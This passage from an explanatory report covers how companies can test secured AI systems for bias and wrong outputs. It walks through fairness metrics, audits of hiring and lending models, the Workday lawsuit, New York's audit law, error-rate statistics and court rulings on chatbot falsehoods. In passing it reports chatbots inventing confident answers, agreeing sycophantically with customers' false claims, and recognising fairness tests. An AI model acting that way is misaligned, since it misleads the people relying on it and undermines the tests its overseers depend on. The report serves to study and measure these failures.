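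The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but by January 2026 it had moved the target to the quarter from April to June. In late October 2026, the newest document on the project's page was still the January outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. NIST plans to complete the series in 2027. The project's stated purpose is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the final version is unlikely to treat bias as a separate subject.

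The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that spring (TS 104 223) and later into a European Standard (EN 304 223). The standard sets baseline security requirements under thirteen principles that run from design to the disposal of data and models. One principle covers monitoring the system's behaviour, which might reveal drift as well as attacks, and another covers human responsibility for the system. A retailer that wants a settled text today could start with the ETSI standard and use NIST's drafts for detail, but it would still have to write the row about applicants over fifty itself.

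### What NIST found missing in 2023, and what has changed

Appendix B of the AI RMF also lists five things that earlier frameworks and guidance were "unable to" do. NIST had to justify introducing a new framework, but the same appendix recommends existing guidance, including the Cybersecurity Framework, for security and privacy. The list is therefore a fairly good test of how far security guidance has come.

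The first item was that existing guidance was inadequate for managing harmful bias. Security guidance has not closed this gap, and little of it is intended to. The Cyber AI Profile excludes bias from its scope, and the predictive overlay mentions it as a possible effect of a change.

The risks of generative AI came second. Much new guidance covers them, but the broadest of it is not security guidance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI governance instruments, counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 actions in the Generative AI Profile, which NIST added to the AI RMF in 2024. Information security is one of the twelve areas, and confidently false statements are another. The security overlay for generative AI is due to follow the one for predictive AI, which has not yet reached a public draft. The retailer can therefore find advice on its chatbot's invented refunds,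 but only if someone looks beyond security guidance.

The third gap concerned attacks on machine learning. NIST named evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that the model misjudges; model extraction, which means copying a model by sending it queries; membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data; and attacks on availability. Security guidance has made the most progress on this gap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's catalogue of attacks and mitigations, and the overlays link it to specific controls. Together they provide the missing vocabulary and some of the missing controls. Megas and colleagues caution that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model or its training data, which makes them hard to mitigate even once found.

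NIST's fourth complaint was that guidance did not account for the complex attack surface of AI systems (all the places where an attacker could get at them) or for security abuses that AI makes possible. The Cyber AI Profile addresses both. Its advice on securing AI covers models, data, supply chains and the systems an AI depends on, and a separate part covers attackers who use AI to find weaknesses or write convincing e-mails. The profile would close the gap, but it is a preliminary draft.

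The last item combines several problems: AI from third parties, models trained in one domain and adapted for another, and "off-label" use, meaning uses the system's maker never intended. The overlay outline covers both models hosted by a third party and those a company runs itself, and it proposes controls for checking where components come from and whether they are genuine. These controls help with supplier risks but do little about off-label use. If the retailer's model was trained on the hiring of warehouse staff and a manager starts using it to rank accountants, the controls would not catch the misuse, because the supplier is still genuine and the file is intact.

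Under the strict definitions in the retailer's table, security guidance has not fully closed any of the five gaps. It has partly closed the three that concern attacks and suppliers, helped somewhat with the one on generative AI, and has not narrowed the one on bias. *AI Security Priorities* still lists establishing AI security standards as a task in July 2026, and ranks it seventh for cost-effectiveness. It calls for standards that protect against unintentional failures as well as attacks, which is a broader scope than that of NIST's drafts. If standards bodies adopted that scope, security guidance would cover some of the work that now falls outside it.

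### Published comparisons, and how far to trust them

Several comparisons of frameworks already exist, and a company might want to use one instead of doing its own. Their results look precise, but they are worth checking closely before anyone copies the ratings into a board paper.

Salahuddin and colleagues identified ten causes of failure in how public bodies govern AI and security, then checked how fully the texts of five frameworks cover each one: the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, COBIT (a framework for governing IT), the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. They rated coverage as full in six of the fifty cases, partial in 23 and absent in 21. ISO/IEC 27001 fully covers two causes, supply chain exposure and data sovereignty. They found that none of the frameworks covers shadow AI or alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many false alarms that they miss real ones.

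The two AI frameworks do not score much higher than the others. ISO/IEC 42001 is rated full on one cause, partial on five and none on four, the same as the Cybersecurity Framework. These totals depend on which causes are listed, so they do not necessarily mean that a new AI standard adds little. Several of the causes concern the workload of security staff, which is mostly outside the scope of an AI standard, and none is simply a biased or false output.

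Some of the ratings are also doubtful. The paper rates the AI RMF as fully covering opaque decisions because of its "Explain function", but the framework has no such function. Its four functions, as the paper itself states, are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The paper also says no framework addresses one cause, the lack of any unit responsible for employees' use of AI, after rating all five as partial on it. The "none" for shadow AI under ISO/IEC 27001 seems too harsh. Annex A includes controls on acceptable use, cloud services, web filtering and data leakage. They don't mention chatbots, but they are surely "relevant general guidance" that needs adapting, which is how the paper defines partial. Salahuddin and colleagues call their matrix a set of analytical judgements and accept that practitioners may achieve different coverage.

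*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is the other source of widely quotable numbers. It works in the opposite direction, examining how well AI governance documents serve as security guides. Five researchers read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, an AI toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. They found 136 concerns, meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. An undefined phrase such as "acceptable limits" could count as one. They scored each concern by multiplying probability, from 1 to 5, by impact, from 1 to 4, and also assigned it a risk level. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset, and a finding was kept only if three of them supported it.

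The headline result is that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75% and the ICO toolkit 80%. A reader would naturally take this to mean that the AI RMF deals with about 31% of AI security risks. The formula measures something else:

gap percentage = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns found) × 100

The percentage is the share of the faults found in a framework that the researchers considered serious. A framework with one serious fault and no others would score 100%, while one with fifty serious faults and fifty minor ones would score 50%. The percentage therefore does not show how many AI risks a framework covers.

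The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts. For the AI RMF, the first version reports 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns out of 78, or 63%. The same calculation gives 61% for ALTAI (17 of 28) and 63% for the ICO toolkit (19 of 30), so the apparent ranking of the three documents almost disappears. Madhavan and colleagues kept the headline figures when they revised the paper in July 2025. Their explanation of what caused the concerns is more useful. In the AI RMF, 32 of the 78 concerns involved under-defined processes, and another 20 involved ambiguous wording. This supports Huwyler's point that an organisation has to supply its own method.

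The researchers agreed closely on how to read the documents, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. That agreement does not show what happens in an organisation that uses them. The study assessed each document on its own and assumed flawless implementation. It can therefore overstate the remaining risk, because a real company would combine the AI RMF with a security programme that fills many of the gaps. It can also understate the risk, because a framework may contain an excellent control that nobody operates.

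Raters may also have an interest in the result. Cisco compared its AI security framework with four alternatives on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and content safety. It gave its own framework "Yes" on all seven, and gave the alternatives three "Yes" ratings out of a possible 28. Cisco chose the dimensions, and they match the features it designed its framework to have.

A better test would start with actual harm. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) partly does this by coding 480 AI incidents against the EU AI Act, the AI RMF and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires. High alignment with the AI RMF was found in 48.8%, but largely because organisations withdrew the system after the harm.

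This study is limited because it relies on public records. The 77.1% is not a rate of lawbreaking, because a company may have monitored its system carefully without publishing anything about it, and because the EU has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. A collection of incidents also leaves out the harms that controls prevented, so it cannot show how often a framework works. Even so, it can show that organisations act only after something has gone wrong while using a framework that looks strong on monitoring, which reading the framework alone would not reveal.

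The retailer can check its own table the same way. It could take the last twenty complaints, reversed decisions and mishaps involving an AI system, match each to a row, and look at the rating the assessors gave that row. If several match rows marked "full", the ratings are wrong. If some match no row, the list of risks is too short.

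## How to test a secured system for bias

In the retailer's table, the row about applicants over fifty lists no control and no evidence because nobody has compared the screening model's scores by age. That comparison would test for bias, which is a systematic difference in a system's errors or decisions between groups of people.

### How bias arises without an attacker

A model can be biased because its training data includes too few people from some group. For example, a model trained almost entirely on CVs from people under forty may misjudge qualifications that schools stopped awarding in the 1990s.

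The labels can also cause bias. A label is the answer a model learns to predict, and in hiring it is usually a manager's past decision. If those decisions were lopsided, the model learns the managers' preferences even from accurate records, and collecting more records from the same managers doesn't help.

Bias can also enter through proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected trait. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, gives the examples of zip codes, which correlate with race because of segregation, and job sectors that employ mostly one gender. Deleting the date of birth from a CV achieves little if the year of graduation remains, because that reveals age almost as well. Greater accuracy does not guarantee fairness either. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a finding by Fuster and colleagues that machine-learned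 credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional ones but had larger racial disparities.

A biased model can pass access reviews, file checks and penetration tests, because none of them compares how groups of applicants fare. Any single rejection can look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone counts outcomes by group.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the model passes on to recruiters. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers traits such as race and sex but not age, although the same calculation can be done for age.

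Suppose the model selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio is 0.70 and fails the rule.

The ratio does not take account of luck, so testers also calculate a z-score. This is the difference between the two rates divided by the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. In the example, p is 510/2,000, or 0.255. The denominator is 0.0195, so z is 0.09/0.0195, or about 4.6. If the model selected both groups at the same underlying rate, a z-score above 2 or below −2 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty.

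| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z-score | Likely range of the true gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 4.6 | 5 to 13 |
| 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0.73 | 0.9 | −9 to 25 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,700 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 4.7 | 2 to 4 |

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the retailer can rule out chance as the explanation for the gap. But the men who applied may have had more relevant experience, so the retailer does not yet know whether the model treats equally good candidates differently. It has to find out which features affect the scores most and whether they matter for the job.

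With 50 in each group, the ratio is almost as low but the result is inconclusive. The true gap could be 25 percentage points against women or 9 in their favour, so the retailer would be wrong to report either that the model is biased or that it passed. If the true rates are 30% and 21%, the retailer needs about 370 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that hires slowly may have to pool a year of applications to reach that number.

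The last row passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is real. The model selected 300 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. A company that checks only the ratio will miss small gaps in large numbers of decisions.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates do not reflect who was qualified. Another measure, equal error rates, requires the model to reject qualified men and qualified women at the same rate, and to accept unqualified men and unqualified women at the same rate.

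A model can satisfy that measure and still fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 400 of 1,000 male applicants are qualified but only 200 of 1,000 female applicants are. These shares, 40% and 20%, are called base rates.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 60 of 600 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Selection rate | 36% | 23% |
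| Share of those selected who are qualified | 83% | 65% |

The error rates are identical for men and women, but the impact ratio is 0.64. To select women at the men's rate, the model would have to select 130 more women. Only 50 qualified women remain unselected, so at least 80 of the 130 would be unqualified, and the share of unqualified women selected would rise from 10% to at least 20%. The model's results also fail a third measure, because a selected woman is less likely to be qualified than a selected man.

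Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Suppose a share b of a group's applicants is qualified, and the model selects a share t of the qualified applicants and a share f of the unqualified ones. The group's selection rate is then tb + f(1 − b). If two groups have the same t and f but different b, their selection rates must differ unless t equals f, in which case the model's selections do not distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

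Someone therefore has to choose a measure and give reasons. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a comparison by Kozodoi and colleagues, who recommend equal error rates for credit scoring because the cost of lending to someone who defaults differs from the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. The same reasoning could apply to hiring, but only if the retailer trusts its record of who was qualified. If managers used to underrate women, the base rates contain that bias, and equal error rates would preserve it. The retailer also seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed. It could ask recruiters to assess a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing names or scores, which would at least give it a second opinion.

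### What audits of language models have found

Many screening tools now use large language models, which researchers can test without waiting for real applicants. Researchers write pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group, such as the name, and count how often the model treats the two differently. Economists developed this method, called a correspondence audit, to test human employers.

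In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models, which had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. It gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of those it answered yes only for the White-sounding name. A field experiment on 108 large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

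None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Four showed no clear gap, and nine selected Black names more often, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Results for gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. That may be right, but the evidence for a change between generations is weak because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. They also point out that favouring either group violates the requirement of equal treatment.

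In September 2026, a smaller audit of newer models did not establish any bias. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, varying only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

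Finding no bias means little if the test could not have detected it, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the data. Their test measured a large disparity accurately but could not reliably detect the smallest one. Being listed first helped candidates about as much as, or more than, belonging to any demographic group. When given identical applications side by side, the models usually described the task as a fairness test and always ranked the candidates equally. An employer therefore learns little from such a test about how the model ranks real applicants, whose CVs differ. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several question formats, planting a disparity, and checking that the groups being compared received the same applications.

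The result of a bias test also depends on which output is measured. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnic background but keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions contained phrases such as "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. An employer could therefore find that a model invites women to interview slightly more often but still suggests lower pay for them.

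Testing one trait at a time can also miss a gap. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of about 361,000 résumés, in which An and colleagues found that a model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

The largest gaps appeared in lending, where researchers varied the neighbourhood and left out names. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs made from real US mortgage applications. Each pair showed the same application with its actual neighbourhood, where a minority group was concentrated, and with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with mostly White ones, an impact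 ratio of 0.69 in approvals.

The fourth model refused both versions at nearly the same rate but usually gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version. Those reasons matter because applicants use them to work out what to fix before they reapply. Instructions to ignore neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them, so the retailer can't assume that a fairness instruction in the prompt will work.

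The experiment has limits. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a lender could leave out. The sample also included only applications that real lenders had refused.

Gao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B in their hiring audit, where it favoured Black names more strongly than any other model did. A company that tested it only by swapping names might have concluded that it did not disadvantage minority applicants. The hiring gaps are also small under the four-fifths rule. A gap of three percentage points breaches the rule only if the favoured group's selection rate is about 15% or lower.

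None of these four audits tested age, so the retailer would have to do that itself. Changing an applicant's age is harder than changing a name, because an older applicant normally has a longer work history. The retailer could show only the last ten years of employment and vary the graduation year.

### The Workday lawsuit

The best-known US lawsuit over AI screening of job applicants is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case that began in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's recruitment software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but Mobley argues that it is liable as the employers' agent. The court let the claims proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

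In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Courts examine such groups more strictly once the two sides have exchanged evidence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The case is now at that stage. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants may bring age claims based on a tool's unequal effects, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

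On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject separate classes for race, sex, age and disability that could include millions. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings and notes that they contain Workday's arguments and no findings by the court. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

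Two of those arguments matter to the retailer. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says each customer switches on and configures the features. If that defence succeeds, applicants will have more reason to sue the employers. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others handed over contained no ages. A claim that more than 15,000 people have joined may therefore depend on ages that nobody recorded.

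### New York City's bias-audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to audit tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions on hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so it could miss a tool that marks down older applicants. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio.

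In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. The city mostly waited for complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department.

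Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the city council that summer that the department had received few complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the work (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Given what happened to the test calls, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of whether employers comply. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt's firm advises on such audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

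Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that it lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. For now, an employer should not treat the lack of a complaint from the city as evidence that its tool is fair.

### Testing for bias without hoarding sensitive data

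The retailer cannot calculate selection rates by ethnicity or disability without data on its applicants' ethnicity and disabilities, but its security and privacy staff have good reasons not to want that data. Data the company never collected cannot leak, and the GDPR requires data minimisation, which means holding only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. A company that avoids collecting this data may be unable to find out whether its model discriminates.

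Data minimisation still allows a company to use the data it needs for a stated purpose, but many companies have never listed bias testing as a purpose. The GDPR gives extra protection to data on ethnicity, health and some other traits, but not to data on age or sex, so the retailer could start by testing for bias on those two. For the traits with extra protection, it needs a specific legal basis, and the EU AI Act makes a limited exception for correcting bias.

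The most direct solution is to ask applicants on a separate, voluntary form. The retailer can store the answers apart from the CVs under random identifiers, keep them from recruiters and the model, give testers only the totals, and delete the answers after the test. It already knows how to run these ordinary security controls. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one between 30% and 21%. However, people who expect discrimination may decline to answer, which would distort the result.

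A company can also estimate each applicant's group from surnames and addresses. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, cites work by Elliott and colleagues that used US census surname lists to improve such estimates. The company then doesn't have to ask applicants about their ethnicity, but it still holds guesses about it. Errors in the estimates also tend to hide bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have selection rates of 30% and 21%, and the method assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates become 28.2% and 22.8%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule.

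An outside auditor could instead hold the sensitive data, match it to the model's decisions and return only totals. The retailer then never sees who belongs to which group, but it has to trust another company's security. It should also ask the auditor to leave out groups so small that a total would identify someone.

Correspondence audits use invented applicants, so the retailer can run one before it buys a model and again after each update without asking anyone for personal data. However, they detect only the effects of differences that the testers thought to vary. An invented pair with equal qualifications cannot reveal that the model rewards an unbroken work history, which fewer women have and which may have little to do with the job. To detect that, the retailer needs the outcomes of real applicants, so it should run correspondence audits often and test real outcomes perhaps once a year,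 using data that applicants volunteered.

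## How to measure wrong outputs and loss of accuracy

To learn how often a system is wrong, someone has to compare its outputs with the truth. A bias test compares groups, so a chatbot that misleads all customers equally would pass it. Security controls don't check whether outputs are true. If the fingerprint of a signed model file (a short code computed from its contents) still matches the one taken at delivery, the file hasn't changed, but the model may have been inaccurate from the start or become inaccurate since.

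Correct source documents don't guarantee correct answers either. In April 2025 the chatbot on a German beauty clinic's website answered that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and the two other specialist titles it gave them do not exist. The website had never claimed that the directors held any such title. In the case that followed, the clinic said its developer had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, according to the judgment published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW.

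### Where wrong outputs come from

The clinic's chatbot fabricated fluent answers that had no basis in its documents. People often call this hallucination. One cause is the way developers score models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing always beats leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and beats a blank only when p is above one half. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

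An answer's tone is a poor guide to whether it is fabricated. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with requests for code that cannot exist in theory or that depends on plausible but nonexistent components. Confident fabrication was the most common kind of hallucination in every model. Even among the three models that hallucinated least, only 29% of hallucinations came with any warning that something was wrong.

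Models also make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. If the screening model was trained on British CVs, it may misjudge a Polish vocational certificate, but it will still return a score that looks like any other.

Drift can be sudden. If the retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a chatbot that learned the old figure is wrong as soon as the change takes effect. A supplier can also cause errors by changing a model that used to work. The retailer rents its chatbot's model over the internet, so the supplier can replace it without notice, and the retailer has no model file whose fingerprint it could check to detect the change.

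Users introduce errors too. A customer may write "I have 60 days to return this, right?" and the chatbot may agree even if that is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in small simulated worlds, found a related weakness in models, which consistently relied on statements in their environment over what they had observed directly. Staff can also turn a model's error into harm by trusting it too much, as when a recruiter rejects everyone with a low score without opening a CV.

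### How to measure an error rate

The retailer first has to define an error, because the definition can change the measured error rate more than the choice of chatbot does. In a test of chatbots' answers to voters, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 12% of answers could seriously mislead a voter, since most of the other flagged answers were just incomplete or unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a wider gap in a study by Forum AI, where 90% of the chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but nearly 36% contained a factual error. The retailer might count an answer as wrong if it contradicts company policy or the customer's order record, and count unclear answers separately.

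It then draws a random sample of real conversations from its logs. Made-up questions are useful before launch, but they test the chatbot only on what staff thought to ask. The sample should also cover a long enough period. For example, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending queries over 40 days to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results.

Two people should grade each answer independently against the policy, and a third should settle disagreements. A language model can grade far more answers than people can, but the retailer should first compare the model's grades with people's grades on the same set of answers.

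If the graders examine 600 answers and find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of drawing n answers without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 600 answers, this is 3/600, or 0.5%. The retailer's chatbot gives 40,000 answers a day, so it could still be giving 200 wrong answers a day even though the graders found none.

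When the graders do find errors, the retailer can use a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to calculate the range in which the true error rate probably lies.

| Wrong answers in 600 | Measured rate | Likely range of the true rate | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.5% | 0 to 200 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.5% | 70 to 580 |
| 12 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.5% | 460 to 1,390 |

The overall error rate can hide a much higher rate on one topic. If refund questions make up 5% of the chatbot's traffic, a random sample of 600 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 answers are correct, the true error rate on refund questions could still be nearly 10%, which at 2,000 refund questions a day is almost 200 wrong answers. The retailer should draw a separate sample of refund questions. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 1%, or 20 wrong answers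 a day.

The rule of three also assumes that the graders catch every error. If they catch only 80%, 600 tests count as 480, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 0.6%, or 250 wrong answers a day.

Management should set the acceptable error rate before it sees any results, and compare that rate with the top of the range. If management will tolerate 40 wrong answers a day, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the retailer needs 3,000 tests without an error to support a claim that the chatbot meets it. Management may well decide that this much grading is worthwhile only for answers that can cost someone money.

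After launch, the retailer needs two kinds of monitoring. To catch a change in the supplier's model, it can send the chatbot the same set of questions every day and compare the replies with verified answers. Someone has to update those answers the same day the policy changes. The retailer also needs to check a fresh random sample of customers' questions every week or month, because the fixed set may not cover new topics.

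### A drift statistic and what it misses

Grading takes time, so many companies also track the inputs, which a computer can do continuously. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of inputs in each category at two points in time:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the earlier share of category i and qᵢ is the later one. Suppose the retailer sorts its chatbot's questions by topic and compares December with January, when people return Christmas presents:

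| Topic | December | January | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Refunds | 30% | 45% | 0.06 |
| Products | 20% | 30% | 0.04 |

The total is 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift, so the retailer would investigate.

A high PSI may not mean anything is wrong, since the chatbot may handle refund questions well. The index measures a change in questions, which may or may not reduce accuracy. It can also miss a serious loss of accuracy. If the refund period changes and customers keep asking the same questions in the same proportions, the PSI is zero even if every answer about the refund period is now wrong. The index also misses changes within a category, such as a new product that accounts for half the refund questions. A high PSI is therefore a good reason to grade more answers, but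 a low PSI doesn't justify grading fewer.

### What recent tests have found

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services. Researchers asked common questions, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions, and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

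According to Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The services also changed during the study. Over the whole period they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media. If a company had built a product on one of these services, the product's answers could have changed even though the company had changed nothing.

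Claude does much better on a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals don't affect it. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as that scale implies, Claude answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Progress has been fast. In November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, even though that version of the test had easier questions (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

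The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined. A model that declined every question would therefore score zero. Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest rates, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%. Claude's rate is about 57% (12 of 21), even though it gives more right answers than any other model.

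Claude's first place on recall is compatible with its poor result on voting logistics. Polling rules differ by state and change between elections, whereas the benchmark mostly rewards recall of settled facts. The two tests may also have used different versions of Claude. A retailer's refund policy is more like a polling rule than a settled fact. The benchmark can help the retailer choose a model, but the retailer can learn how often customers get wrong answers only by checking a sample of its own chatbot's answers.

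### Who answers for a false answer

Courts have so far shown little sympathy for companies that blame their chatbots for wrong information. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages to a man who had relied on its chatbot's fare information when he booked a flight. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

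In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm barred the German clinic from repeating the false titles. The clinic faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, but the court treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the clinic's control. After the consumer association complained, the clinic had quickly stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor. The court concluded that the clinic could reasonably have done this before launch, since patients were bound to ask about its doctors' qualifications. It also rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes, noting that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

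The judges did not decide whether a company is liable when a user's leading question prompts a sycophantic false answer. They allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website.

Liability can also extend to false statements about outsiders. Later the same month, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the linked pages, but The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that none of those pages made the connection. The ruling is not final. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno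 (2026) sees German courts converging on the same result through different areas of law and cites similar decisions in Frankfurt and Hamburg.

The Hamm court's reasoning gives the retailer a practical reason to test obvious questions before launch. If a customer sues over a false refund promise, the retailer will want a dated record of the refund questions it tested, the errors it found and what it did about them.

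### Which remedies reduce errors

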